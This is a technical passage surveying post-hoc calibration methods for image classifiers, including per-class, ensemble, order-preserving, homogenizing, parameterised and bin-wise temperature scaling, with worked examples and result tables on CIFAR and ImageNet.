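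The same search works when the groups are predicted classes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses the predicted-class form and applies expectation consistency to one class at a time on validation data. The per-logit form can't be fitted one class at a time in this way, because changing one class's temperature also changes the confidence of predictions for the others.

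### Fifty images per class

On CIFAR-100, 5,000 calibration images leave about 50 per class. If the network is 75% accurate, it misclassifies about 12 of those 50. Chance typically moves that number up or down by three, so one class might have 9 errors and another 16 even if the network is equally reliable on both. Their measured accuracies would be 82% and 68%, and fitting a temperature to each class would give them different values because of chance.

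The table shows how the problem depends on the dataset, using the usual calibration sets and typical accuracies:

| Dataset | Calibration images per class | Accuracy | Errors per class | Standard error of a class's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 94% | 30 | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 75% | 12 or 13 | 6.1 points |
| ImageNet | 25 | 76% | 6 | 8.5 points |

The last column gives a rough test of whether separate temperatures are worth fitting. A single temperature leaves some gap between confidence and accuracy in each class. Class temperatures can remove those gaps, but they add an error about as large as the standard error. So they help on CIFAR-100 only if the gaps typically exceed about six points, or somewhat less if confidence varies a lot within each class. On CIFAR-10, gaps of slightly more than one point are enough.

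Frenkel and Goldberger's 2022 results for vector scaling, which adds offsets to the same multipliers, fit this pattern. Vector scaling had a lower ECE than a single temperature on four of five CIFAR-10 networks, one of five CIFAR-100 networks and neither of two ImageNet networks. Each ECE is a single figure without error bars, and several of the differences are small.

Small groups are also more likely to contain no errors, which drives the fitted temperature towards zero. If the network is right 95% of the time when it predicts a certain class, there is an 8% chance that it makes no mistakes on 50 such images, and a 28% chance with 25 images. With a hundred classes, this could easily happen to a few of the temperatures, even though a single temperature fitted to all 5,000 images would avoid this problem.

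The shortage affects other methods that treat classes separately. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) describes it in calibration methods that split a K-class problem into K yes-or-no problems. When K is large, each of those problems has many negative examples and too few positive ones.

### Sharing information between classes

Zhao and colleagues propose tying the temperatures together. With βₖ = 1/Tₖ, they add a shared value β₀ and require

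$$|\beta_k - \beta_0| \le \Gamma \quad \text{for every class } k$$

If β₀ is 0.5 and Γ is 0.1, for example, every temperature must lie between 1.67 and 2.5. Setting Γ to zero gives ordinary temperature scaling, and an infinite Γ leaves the class temperatures independent of each other. The user has to choose Γ, whereas the penalty in structured vector scaling adjusts automatically to the size of the calibration set.

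They also prove a bound on the error from using a finite calibration set. The proof replaces the range of possible temperatures with a fine grid. For each grid point, it bounds the probability that the average loss on the calibration set is far from the average loss on new images, then adds up these probabilities. With K independent temperatures, the grid has many more points, so the guarantee is weaker.

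When Γ is very small, the bound does not depend on the number of classes, K. When the classes are independent and the network predicts them about equally often, the error is proportional to √(K/n), where n is the number of calibration images. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many images per class.

The bound is too loose to say how many images are enough. For independent classes, one of its terms is

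$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where m is the expected number of calibration images for the least often predicted class, and the guarantee holds for all classes with probability at least 1 − K(δ + e^(−m/8)). With 100 classes and m = 50, this term is nearly 4 even for the largest δ that leaves any guarantee at all. The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so a bound of 4 gives no information. To bring this one term below 1 with 95% probability would take about 1,200 images per class.

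Zhao and colleagues didn't test the sharing in their experiments, where they set Γ to infinity and let each temperature take any positive value.

### The experiments with noisy labels

Separate temperatures are most useful when classes are miscalibrated in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues created that situation by adding wrong labels to the training data. In their theoretical example of why this works, 30% of the labels in a two-class training set are flipped, so a simple classifier learns a confidence of 0.7. It is underconfident because it may be right every time on correctly labelled test images.

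In one experiment, a Wide ResNet was trained on CIFAR-100 after 30% of the training labels in half the classes were replaced with random ones. The calibration set had 50 correctly labelled images per class. On test images from the noisy classes, the network's average confidence was 62.7% and its accuracy was 68.9%. On the clean classes, its average confidence was 78.1% and its accuracy was 76.8%.

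They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet and 500 calibration images per class. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column is the ECE for the worst class, computed separately on the images assigned to each predicted class:

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Worst-class ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | No correction | 71.53% | 3.78% | 36.83% |
| | Single temperature | 71.53% | 3.64% | 32.74% |
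| | Predicted-class temperatures | 71.53% | 3.21% | 23.70% |
| | Vector scaling | 72.82% | 3.26% | 18.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | No correction | 86.98% | 6.50% | 21.09% |
| | Single temperature | 86.98% | 3.69% | 13.85% |
| | Predicted-class temperatures | 86.98% | 1.19% | 5.46% |
| | Vector scaling | 87.27% | 1.31% | 4.37% |

On CIFAR-10, separate temperatures cut the ECE to a third of its value with a single temperature. On CIFAR-100, the improvement was only 0.43 points, and each ECE figure had a reported spread of more than 0.2 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is simpler and easier to overfit, which leaves more miscalibration to correct. Another possible explanation is that each CIFAR-10 temperature was fitted on ten times as many images as each CIFAR-100 temperature.

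The worst-class figures for CIFAR-100 are partly noise. Each class has only about 100 test images, and if they were spread evenly over ten confidence bins, even a perfectly calibrated class would have an ECE of about 10%. The worst of 100 such classes would have a higher ECE. With 1,000 test images per class, as on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 3%.

Vector scaling did about as well as predicted-class temperatures on ECE, and it had a lower worst-class error on both datasets. It also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.29 points. But among the classes Zhao and colleagues plotted, it lowered accuracy on the noisy classes and raised it on the clean ones. Someone who needs to recognise the noisy classes reliably might prefer a correction that doesn't change the predictions.

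### When better classes give a worse total

Zhao and colleagues also reduced the number of training images in half the classes. Predicted-class temperatures again had a lower worst-class ECE than a single temperature, but the single temperature sometimes had the lower overall ECE. They explain this with two equally common classes whose predictions fall in the same confidence bin:

| | Accuracy | Confidence, single temperature | Confidence, class temperatures |
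|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Class 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The single temperature is wrong by 0.08 on each class, but the errors cancel when the bin combines them, so its ECE is zero. The class temperatures are wrong by only 0.02 on each class, but in the same direction, which gives an ECE of 0.02. Qian, Liang and Adams point out that better calibration within classes doesn't necessarily improve a model's overall performance. In this example, though, the class temperatures give better probabilities, an improvement that log loss or the Brier score would reflect but ECE does not.

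### Temperatures for groups of classes

Similar classes can share a temperature, so that each temperature is fitted to more images. Zhao and colleagues suggest grouping classes with similar label noise or similar numbers of training images, though they didn't try it. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, two groups of 50 classes would have had about 2,500 calibration images each, and the standard error of a group's accuracy would have been below one percentage point. However, the groups must be known in advance, which is easy only when the experimenter has added the noise.

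Recent work applies the idea outside standard image benchmarks. *MT-CC* (2026) uses temperatures for several groups in class-incremental learning, where a network learns new classes in stages. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) divides the items a model must decide on into buckets and fits one temperature to each. It tries 60 values between 0.2 and 20, each about 8% above the last, and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. For one small bucket, the 95% interval from 300 random resamples ran from 0.20, the smallest value the search allowed, to 0.88. The paper warns against trusting the temperature of a 25-item bucket to the second decimal, and 25 is also the usual number of calibration images per class on ImageNet.

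Some of the difference in calibration between classes may come from how confident the network tends to be on each class. In their medical imaging study, Frenkel and Goldberger found that some classes were worse calibrated than others, including emphysema on chest X-rays and melanocytic nevi (moles) in skin photographs. They then applied a correction based only on the network's confidence, not the predicted class, and calibration improved for most classes. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) likewise argues that one correction for all images is often too coarse, but it sets the temperature from the margin of each prediction instead of its class.

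## Ensemble temperature scaling and other nonlinear maps that keep the class order

Fitting a separate temperature for each class requires enough calibration images of every class. A correction can avoid this requirement by treating all classes alike and varying its strength with the logits. If it must also leave every predicted class unchanged, it has to be nonlinear, because by Mattei and Loureiro's theorem the only linear maps that do so are those that scale all logits by a single temperature.

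### Averaging three predictions

Ensemble temperature scaling, the method of Zhang, Kailkhura and Han (2020), in *Mix-n-Match*, takes a weighted average of the temperature-scaled prediction, the original prediction and the uniform distribution:

$$q_k = w_1\,p_k(T) + w_2\,p_k(1) + w_3\,\frac{1}{K}$$

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Together with T, that makes three free parameters for any number of classes. For an image with logits (4, 2, 1), a temperature of 2 and weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give:

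| Prediction | Weight | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, T = 2 | 0.8 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| Original | 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Weighted average | | 0.620 | 0.230 | 0.150 |

The method keeps the class order because the classes have the same order in the first two predictions, and the third, the uniform distribution, adds the same amount to each class. The order would be lost only if the uniform distribution had a weight of 1. The method is nonlinear because it averages probabilities rather than logits.

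The uniform part gives every probability a floor of w₃/K. With ten classes and w₃ = 0.03, every probability lies between 0.003 and 0.973, so the log loss for a confident mistake is at most 5.8. A single temperature provides no floor, because a class's probability keeps approaching zero as its logit falls further below the largest one. Laplace smoothing also provides a floor, but its weight is fixed at 1/(n+1) rather than fitted to the data.

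A floor is the right correction when some errors have nothing to do with the logits. Suppose a two-class network's logits are twice as large as they should be, and 3% of the images carry a random label. Half the images have a gap of 4 between their two logits and the other half a gap of 20. The best single temperature is 2.90:

| Logit gap | Accuracy | Original confidence | T = 2.90 | T = 2 with 3% uniform |
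|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.869 | 0.982 | 0.799 | 0.869 |
| 20 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| Average log loss | | 0.421 | 0.255 | 0.233 |

The single temperature leaves the network underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second. Matching confidence to accuracy in both groups would require a temperature of 2.11 for the first and 4.78 for the second.

The ensemble can also raise moderate confidences while lowering extreme ones. With T = 0.5 and weights of 0.97, 0 and 0.03, the confidence of a two-class prediction rises from 0.73 to 0.87 if the logit gap is 1, and falls from 0.99995 to 0.985 if the gap is 10. Such a mixture could correct a network that is underconfident at moderate confidences and overconfident at extreme ones. Temperature scaling alone can fit T = 1 to such a network, which leaves its confidences unchanged.

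Ensemble temperature scaling can't correct a network that is overconfident only on difficult images and reliable when it is nearly certain. Such a network needs a temperature that falls as the logit gap widens. When the network is very confident, the softest prediction in the average supplies most of the probability that goes to the other classes. With two classes, the temperature that would reproduce the ensemble's confidence therefore never falls as the gap widens.

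### One fit or two stages

Zhang and colleagues define the fit as a single minimisation over the temperature and the weights, and they used squared error as the loss in their experiments. One can also fit T alone first, then hold it fixed and fit the weights. The second step is easy because the prediction is linear in the weights, so both the log loss and the squared error are convex in them. The joint problem is not convex in general.

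The drawback of fitting in two stages is that the first temperature has to compensate for errors that the uniform part will later absorb. In the example, the first stage gives a temperature of 2.90 instead of 2. The original prediction can then offset this error in the average, and weights of about 0.54, 0.43 and 0.03 reproduce both groups' accuracies even at the wrong temperature. With many different logit gaps, the match would only be approximate.

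Zhang and colleagues argue that a correction should preserve accuracy, need little data and be able to represent many kinds of miscalibration, and that no earlier method met all three requirements. They report "remarkably better data-efficiency and expressive power" from ensembles and from compositions, which apply one correction after another. Their learning curves start at 128 calibration images, but they estimate how much data a method needs only for corrections based on isotonic regression, not for the three parameters of ensemble temperature scaling.

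In the noisy-label example, the uniform weight depends mainly on mistakes among the confident images. With 5,000 calibration images, the confident half contains about 38 mistakes, enough to estimate the 3% weight to within about half a percentage point. With 200 images, it would contain one or two mistakes on average, with a 22% chance of none. If the whole calibration set contains no mistakes, the uniform part gets no weight and the fit fails as it does for ordinary temperature scaling.

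Berta and colleagues include ensemble temperature scaling among the methods they rank on ImageNet in CalArena.

### Rescaling the gaps between sorted logits

A small neural network can make a much wider range of corrections and still keep the class order. *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues, 2020) calls a map intra-order-preserving if its outputs always have the same ranking as its inputs, including ties. "Intra" refers to the order of the classes within one image.

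Their construction sorts the logits from largest to smallest and takes the gaps between neighbours. A network computes a positive multiplier for each gap. The method multiplies the gaps, adds them up from the bottom to get new scores, and returns each score to its original class:

$$s_{(i)} = \sum_{j=i}^{K-1} m_j(z)\,\bigl(z_{(j)} - z_{(j+1)}\bigr) + c$$

Here z₍₁₎ is the largest logit, z₍₂₎ the second largest and so on, and the softmax cancels the constant c. The network's last layer applies the function log(1 + eˣ), which is positive for any input, so all the multipliers are positive and none can reverse a gap. If all the multipliers equal 1/T, the result is temperature scaling.

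The logits (4, 2, 1) have gaps of 2 and 1. Different multipliers give:

| Multipliers | New gaps | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (T = 2) | 1, 0.5 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 |
| 0.3, 1 | 0.6, 1 | 0.57, 0.31, 0.12 |
| 0.68, 0.01 | 1.36, 0.01 | 0.66, 0.17, 0.17 |

The map in the last row nearly solves the earlier problem of 100 images with class frequencies of 0.66, 0.14 and 0.20. Its log loss is 0.877, compared with 0.904 at the best temperature and 0.871 with a separate offset for each class. It can make the probabilities of classes 2 and 3 almost equal, but it can't make class 3 more probable than class 2.

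Rahimi and colleagues proved that every continuous order-preserving map has this general form, with each gap replaced by a quantity that is zero at a tie and positive otherwise. Their network covers slightly fewer maps because it computes that quantity as the gap times a multiplier, which restricts the map's behavior near ties.

They tested three versions, which differ in how much the classes share:

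- The general version gives the network the logits in class order, so the multipliers can depend on which class is ahead.
- The order-invariant version gives it the sorted logits. Swapping two classes' logits then simply swaps their outputs, and what the network learns from one class applies to all.
- The diagonal version applies one increasing function to every logit separately. A small network learns the slope of this function, which must be positive, and numerical integration turns the slope into the function.

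Ensemble temperature scaling treats all classes alike, so it belongs to the order-invariant family, though it has three parameters instead of a network. The general and order-invariant versions can also correct the pattern that the ensemble cannot, because their multipliers can rise as the gaps widen. But this freedom also allows the correction to lower a class's score when its logit rises, a risk that only the diagonal version rules out.

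### Results on 14 networks

Rahimi and colleagues compared the corrections on 14 networks trained on CIFAR, ImageNet, house numbers, cars and birds. They fitted all the order-preserving maps by log loss with a penalty on squared parameters, and chose each network's size by cross-validation. The table shows six of the 14:

| Dataset and network | ECE, temperature | ECE, diagonal | ECE, order-invariant | Log loss, temperature | Log loss, diagonal | Log loss, order-invariant |
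|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.13% | 0.67% | 0.61% | 0.209 | 0.207 | 0.205 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 2.38% | 5.07% | 1.19% | 1.092 | 1.101 | 1.080 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 0.90% | 0.75% | 0.98% | 1.057 | 1.060 | 1.061 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 2.08% | 0.87% | 1.09% | 0.942 | 0.926 | 0.929 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 1.98% | 1.03% | 1.23% | 0.909 | 0.889 | 0.896 |
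| ImageNet, PNASNet-5 | 7.13% | 1.17% | 0.84% | 0.758 | 0.656 | 0.657 |

The diagonal and order-invariant versions improved on temperature scaling more consistently when there were many classes. Both had a lower log loss than temperature scaling on all seven networks with at least 196 classes. On the seven networks with ten or a hundred classes, the diagonal version had a lower log loss on only one and the order-invariant version on three.

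PNASNet-5 gained the most. Before calibration, it was underconfident, with an ECE of 6.10% and a log loss of 0.802. Temperature scaling lowered the log loss but raised the ECE, because the calibration error varied with confidence and a single temperature left some predictions underconfident and others overconfident. The diagonal version lowered the log loss by more than three times as much as temperature scaling did.

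Averages over all 14 networks depend on the measure. The table gives each error as a fraction of the uncorrected network's:

| Measure | Temperature | Dirichlet | Diagonal | Order-invariant | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Log loss | 0.766 | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.751 | 0.765 |
| Brier score | 0.936 | 0.930 | 0.924 | 0.929 | 0.931 |

The diagonal version's ECE is about a third lower than temperature scaling's. The differences in log loss and Brier score are much smaller, partly because both scores also include refinement error.

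The order constraint matters more than the number of parameters. Without it, a neural network fitted to the ImageNet logits of ResNet-152 lowered accuracy by 33.4 percentage points and raised the ECE to 12.97%. The order-invariant network for the same classifier had about 324,000 parameters, roughly 13 times the number of calibration images, and still beat temperature scaling. The diagonal version had about 140 parameters.

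When Rahimi and colleagues shrank the calibration sets in steps to a tenth of their original size, the order-preserving maps and temperature scaling deteriorated less than Dirichlet calibration and matrix scaling. Applying any of the corrections took less than half a millisecond per image. Fitting the order-preserving maps takes more work than fitting a single temperature, because it involves training networks of several sizes on several folds.

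### Homogenizing maps

The diagonal function can be much simpler than a neural network. Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, use a curve with two or three parameters. They also want the curve to make every prediction more uniform, as temperatures above 1 do.

Qian and colleagues call this property homogenization and define it with a cutoff. Classes with probabilities at or below the cutoff gain probability, classes above it lose some, and no class from the lower group overtakes one from the upper group. For example, raising the temperature to 2 for logits of (4, 2, 1) moves probability from class 1 to classes 2 and 3. They proved that homogenization never lowers the entropy or raises the confidence. They also proved that an order-preserving map homogenizes the probabilities for every image if it never widens the gap between any two logits.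 For a single function applied to every logit, this means a slope between 0 and 1.

Their function has a slope that starts near c for low logits and falls towards zero for high ones:

$$g'(z) = c\,\sigma\bigl(-a(z-b)\bigr), \qquad g(z) = -\frac{c}{a}\log\bigl(1 + e^{-a(z-b)}\bigr)$$

The parameter b sets where the slope falls, and a sets how quickly it falls. This curve is a form of the softplus function, a smooth bend between two straight lines. If b is very large, the slope is almost constant over the range of the logits, so the map is close to temperature scaling with T = 1/c.

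The table compares the confidence after a softplus map with a = 1, b = 6 and c = 1 with the confidence at a temperature of 1.5:

| Logits | Original | Softplus | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1) | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.715 |
| (8, 2, 1) | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| (12, 2, 1) | 0.99994 | 0.976 | 0.998 |

The two corrections agree on the second image. The softplus map barely changes the first and lowers the third much further, which suits a network that is overconfident mainly when it is nearly certain. Ensemble temperature scaling behaves similarly, but the softplus map's limit on confidence depends on the logits of the other classes. Adding a constant to all the logits also changes its output, as it does with vector scaling.

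Qian and colleagues fitted three versions. The first fixes c at 1, so it can only make predictions more uniform. The second fits an ordinary temperature T and then sets c to 1/T, so it shrinks every gap at least as much as that temperature would. The third leaves c free, so it can widen some gaps.

They tested the maps on five CIFAR-100 networks, using 8,000 of the 10,000 test images for fitting and 2,000 for testing. All three versions had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all five networks, and leaving c free brought no clear benefit. Each ECE was computed from only 2,000 images, so the consistent improvement across networks is better evidence than the size of any one difference.

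The versions differed more in detecting images that belong to none of the classes. Qian and colleagues mixed the test images with 2,000 photographs of house numbers, and in a second test with 2,000 photographs of classrooms. They used the entropy of each prediction to separate the added photographs from the test images. Temperature scaling and the version with c = 1/T did best and were nearly equal. The unconstrained version did worst, and on the Inception network it did slightly worse than no correction. On two of the five networks, Xception and Inception, it lowered the entropy of the predictions for more than half the house-number images, making those predictions more confident even though none of the classes was correct.

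Qian and colleagues made the map more flexible by adding a learned shift to all of an image's logits, computed as a weighted sum of those logits. The ECE fell slightly, but the unconstrained version's problem with detecting unfamiliar images became noticeably worse, while the version with c = 1/T hardly changed. However, the constrained version lowers confidence on every image at least as much as the fitted temperature, so it leaves the network slightly more underconfident than temperature scaling does.

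Qian and colleagues also adapted the maps to networks that average 200 predictions, each made with a different random part of the network switched off. The softplus maps again had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in many cases, but by a smaller margin.

### Bias towards one class

A map that keeps the class order cannot correct a network's mistakes about which class is more likely. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 and "dog" 0.45 on a group of images, but only 40% of the images show cats. An order-preserving map can lower the probability of "cat" only to just above 0.5. Vector scaling can lower it to 0.4 by subtracting 0.61 from the cat logit.

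A milder bias leaves the predictions right but makes one class's confidence too high, as in the earlier example of a network that is always 80% confident about cats and dogs. Ensemble temperature scaling can't correct this, because both kinds of prediction contain the same two probabilities in a different order. If the logits are also the same two numbers swapped, the order-invariant, diagonal and softplus maps fail for the same reason. The general order-preserving network can multiply the gap between the logits by 0.61 when "cat" is ahead and by 1.58 when "dog" is, which gives the correct confidences of 0.7 and 0.9. But it has to learn such differences from the calibration images of each class. In the experiments by Rahimi and colleagues, it had a lower log loss than temperature scaling on only seven of the 14 networks.

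## Parameterised temperature scaling: a temperature computed for each image

Parameterised temperature scaling uses a small neural network to compute a temperature for each image, then divides all of that image's logits by it. Ordinary temperature scaling does the same division but uses one temperature for every image. Tomani, Cremers and Buettner proposed the method in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) because they suspected that accuracy-preserving corrections had too few parameters to do well.

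### How the network sets the temperature

The network reads the image's ten largest logits, sorted from largest to smallest, and returns the temperature:

$$q = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z}{T(z)}\right), \qquad T(z) = g_\theta\bigl(z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, \dots, z_{(10)}\bigr)$$

The network has two hidden layers of five units each. The first layer has 50 weights and 5 offsets, the second has 25 weights and 5 offsets, and the output layer has 5 weights and 1 offset, for a total of 91 parameters. The total is the same for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because the network uses only the ten largest logits as input.

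The predicted class can't change, because the method multiplies all of an image's logits by the same positive factor, 1/T(z). In the sorted-gap formula of Rahimi and colleagues, this means that every gap of an image gets the same multiplier, though the multiplier can differ between images.

Two images with the same confidence can still receive different corrections. Suppose a network is overconfident when it hesitates between two classes, but reliable when the remaining probability is spread over several. A rule with a single hidden unit can correct this:

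$$T(z) = 1 + 0.2\,\max\bigl(0,\; z_{(2)} - z_{(3)}\bigr)$$

| Logits | Original confidence | Temperature | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2.31, −4) | 0.84 | 2.26 | 0.67 |
| (4, 1.62, 1.62) | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 |

The first image has one strong competing class, so the gap between its second and third logits is 6.31 and its temperature rises to 2.26. The second image has two equal competing classes, and its confidence does not change. A single temperature of 2 would lower the two confidences to 0.69 and 0.62, and no single temperature could lower the first without changing the second.

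Sorting makes the rule the same for every class. An image with logits (−4, 4, 2.31) also gets a temperature of 2.26, although its predicted class is different. The network therefore learns a single rule from all the calibration images, but it can't correct a bias towards one class.

Sorting the logits does not remove a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't affect the rule above, which depends only on a difference between logits, but a fitted network may respond to it, so two images with identical probabilities before scaling could have different confidences after it.

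In the 2021 version, Tomani and colleagues trained the network on a loss that closely resembles ECE. Each training step took 1,000 calibration images, sorted them into bins by confidence, and adjusted the parameters to shrink the squared gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. They switched to squared error for the 2022 conference version.

### Experiments on 11 networks

Tomani and colleagues tested two networks on CIFAR-10, two on CIFAR-100 and seven on ImageNet. They fitted the corrections on 5,000 images for CIFAR and 12,500 for ImageNet, and tested them on 10,000 and 37,500. The learning rate, batch size and number of training steps were the same throughout, so the results didn't depend on tuning for each network. The table gives the ECE, computed with ten bins, for seven of the 11 networks in the 2021 version:

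| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Single temperature | Ensemble temperature scaling | Parameterised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 1.91% | 1.92% | 1.67% | 1.40% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 7.92% | 1.38% | 1.34% | 0.60% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 7.55% | 1.72% | 1.28% | 1.00% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 12.96% | 3.64% | 2.12% | 0.85% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 6.39% | 2.18% | 1.03% | 0.52% |
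| ImageNet, Xception | 13.25% | 4.40% | 1.84% | 1.06% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 2.99% | 5.91% | 2.94% | 1.48% |

Parameterised temperature scaling had the lowest ECE on all 11 networks. A single temperature made EfficientNet-B7's ECE worse, but a more flexible correction halved it. PNASNet-5 showed a similar pattern in the experiments by Rahimi and colleagues.

In the conference version, Tomani and colleagues also removed the nonlinear steps from the network, leaving a temperature that is a weighted sum of the logits. This raised the average ECE on five ImageNet networks from 1.28% to 1.36%, which they took as evidence that the temperature depends nonlinearly on the logits. But using a single temperature for all images gave more than twice the full method's ECE on these networks, so most of the improvement came from letting the temperature vary between images.

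To see how much data the method needs, they fitted the corrections on smaller and smaller parts of the calibration set. The table gives each method's ECE divided by that of parameterised temperature scaling, averaged over the five ImageNet networks. Numbers above 1 mean that parameterised temperature scaling did better:

| Share of the calibration set | Single temperature | Ensemble temperature scaling |
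|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 2.12 | 1.11 |
| 40% | 2.14 | 1.13 |
| 60% | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 2.28 | 1.16 |

With a tenth of the calibration set, or about 1,250 images, parameterised temperature scaling had 2.5 times the ECE of ensemble temperature scaling and also did worse than a single temperature. With 20% or more of the set, it clearly beat the single temperature. Its advantage over the ensemble at these sizes was small and vanished at 60% and 80%, although it has 91 parameters and the ensemble has three.

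### When the training loss resembles the score

A method that minimises something close to ECE has an advantage when ECE is also the score. Frenkel and Goldberger acknowledge this for a single temperature chosen by ECE, calling its better ECE "not surprising".

The problem is more serious when each image has its own temperature, because the correction can then set an image's confidence anywhere between 1/K and 1. Suppose a two-class network is right on 95% of its easy images and 55% of its hard ones, and the two groups are equally large. Confidences of 0.95 and 0.55 give an ECE of zero, but so does a confidence of 0.75 for every image. The first solution is better, with a log loss of 0.44 compared with 0.56, but a loss based only on the gaps between confidence and accuracy is the same for both.

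Tomani and colleagues responded by scoring the method in other ways. Changing the number of bins from 5 to 20 didn't alter the ranking of the temperature methods, but this is weak evidence because every score was still a binned ECE. They also replaced the bins with a smooth estimate of how confidence and accuracy are distributed. In the 2021 results, the method's average ECE over the 11 networks was 40% lower than ensemble temperature scaling's when measured with bins, but only 27% lower with the smooth estimate. On LeNet-5 for CIFAR-100, ensemble temperature scaling had the lower smooth ECE, at 1.07% against 1.24%.

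The conference version adds calibration gain, a measure from *Mix-n-Match* on which higher is better. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, the gain was 1.92 with a single temperature, 2.03 with the ensemble and 2.09 with parameterised temperature scaling. The difference between the last two methods was larger here than on any of the other eight networks, and they tied on two.

Switching to squared error addresses the problem more directly, because it penalises solutions such as giving every image a confidence of 0.75. The average ECE on the five ImageNet networks that appear in both versions rose from 0.85% to 1.28%, and the reported advantage over the ensemble, averaged over all networks, fell from 39% to 30%. Both changes would be expected if part of the original advantage came from training on the score, although other changes to the experiments may have contributed.

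### One temperature for each level of confidence

A network isn't necessary for varying the temperature. Ji, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Bin-wise Temperature Scaling (BTS)*, sort the calibration images into bins by confidence and fit a separate temperature in each bin by log loss. A new image gets the temperature of the bin that contains its original confidence:

$$q = \text{softmax}(z/T_b), \qquad b = \text{the bin containing } \max_k p_k$$

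The two images in the earlier example would therefore share a temperature, since both have a confidence of 0.84.

Ji and colleagues used up to 50 bins with equal numbers of images, except that all images with confidence above 0.999 share one bin. Without this exception, many bins would cover almost identical confidences, because neural networks give so many images a confidence near 1.

Separate temperatures can help when a network is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. A Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 was underconfident when its confidence was below 0.4 and overconfident above that. The many overconfident predictions pushed the single temperature above 1, which made the underconfident predictions even more underconfident.

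Since few images have low confidence, Ji and colleagues also tried adding altered copies of them. They shifted the images in eight bins with confidence below 0.8 a few pixels sideways, which doubled the number of calibration images in those bins. The table gives the ECE for four of their 12 experiments:

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Single temperature | Bins | Bins with added copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
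| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.37% | 0.98% | 0.79% | 0.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 15.79% | 2.54% | 2.28% | 1.29% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 7.16% | 5.01% | 2.97% | 1.74% |
| Birds, ResNet-101 | 2.13% | 2.27% | 1.40% | 1.21% |

Bins beat the single temperature in 11 of the 12 experiments, and bins with added copies beat it in all 12. Changing the brightness or contrast of the copies, or blurring them, worked about as well as shifting them. Ji and colleagues warn that strong alterations would make the calibration images unlike the test images.

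Small bins can have the same problem as calibration sets without errors. Dividing 5,000 images equally into 50 bins puts only 100 in each, so a bin of very confident predictions may well contain no errors. Its temperature would then fall towards zero.

Bin-wise temperature scaling did less well in Frenkel and Goldberger's later comparison. Across 13 networks, its ECE was lower than that of a single temperature on six, higher on six and the same on one. The gains were clearest on ImageNet, where the ECE of a ResNet-152 fell from 2.17% to 1.17%. Bin-wise scaling beat the single temperature on only three of the ten CIFAR networks.

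Frenkel and Goldberger's own method, which matches confidence to accuracy in each bin, had a lower ECE than bin-wise temperature scaling on 12 of the 13 networks and than a single temperature on ten. Scaling can move images into different bins, so the method sorts the images again and refits the temperatures until the error on the calibration set stops improving. A new image goes through the same sequence of corrections. Because the method directly minimises the gap between confidence and accuracy, comparing methods by ECE gives it an advantage over one fitted by log loss.

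### Temperatures from entropy

Entropy depends on all the probabilities, so it can distinguish images that have the same confidence. The two images with confidence 0.84 have entropies of 0.44 and 0.54, the second being higher because its remaining probability is divided between two classes. A simple rule based on entropy could take the form

$$T(z) = \log\bigl(1 + e^{wH(z) + b}\bigr)$$

where H is the entropy of the uncorrected prediction, and w and b are the two numbers to fit. With w = 2 and b = 0.5, the temperatures would be 1.60 and 1.77. The margin between the top two logits, the quantity behind *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, also separates the two images.

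In *Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Robust Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Balanya, Maroñas and Ramos (2022) found that neural networks that compute a temperature do better than simpler methods when calibration data are plentiful, but tend to fail when data are scarce. Parameterised temperature scaling likewise did poorly with a tenth of the ImageNet calibration set. Balanya and colleagues then examined what the networks had learned when data were plentiful, and built the relationship they found between entropy and overconfidence into a simpler method. This method performed as well as the best alternatives and still worked well with little data.

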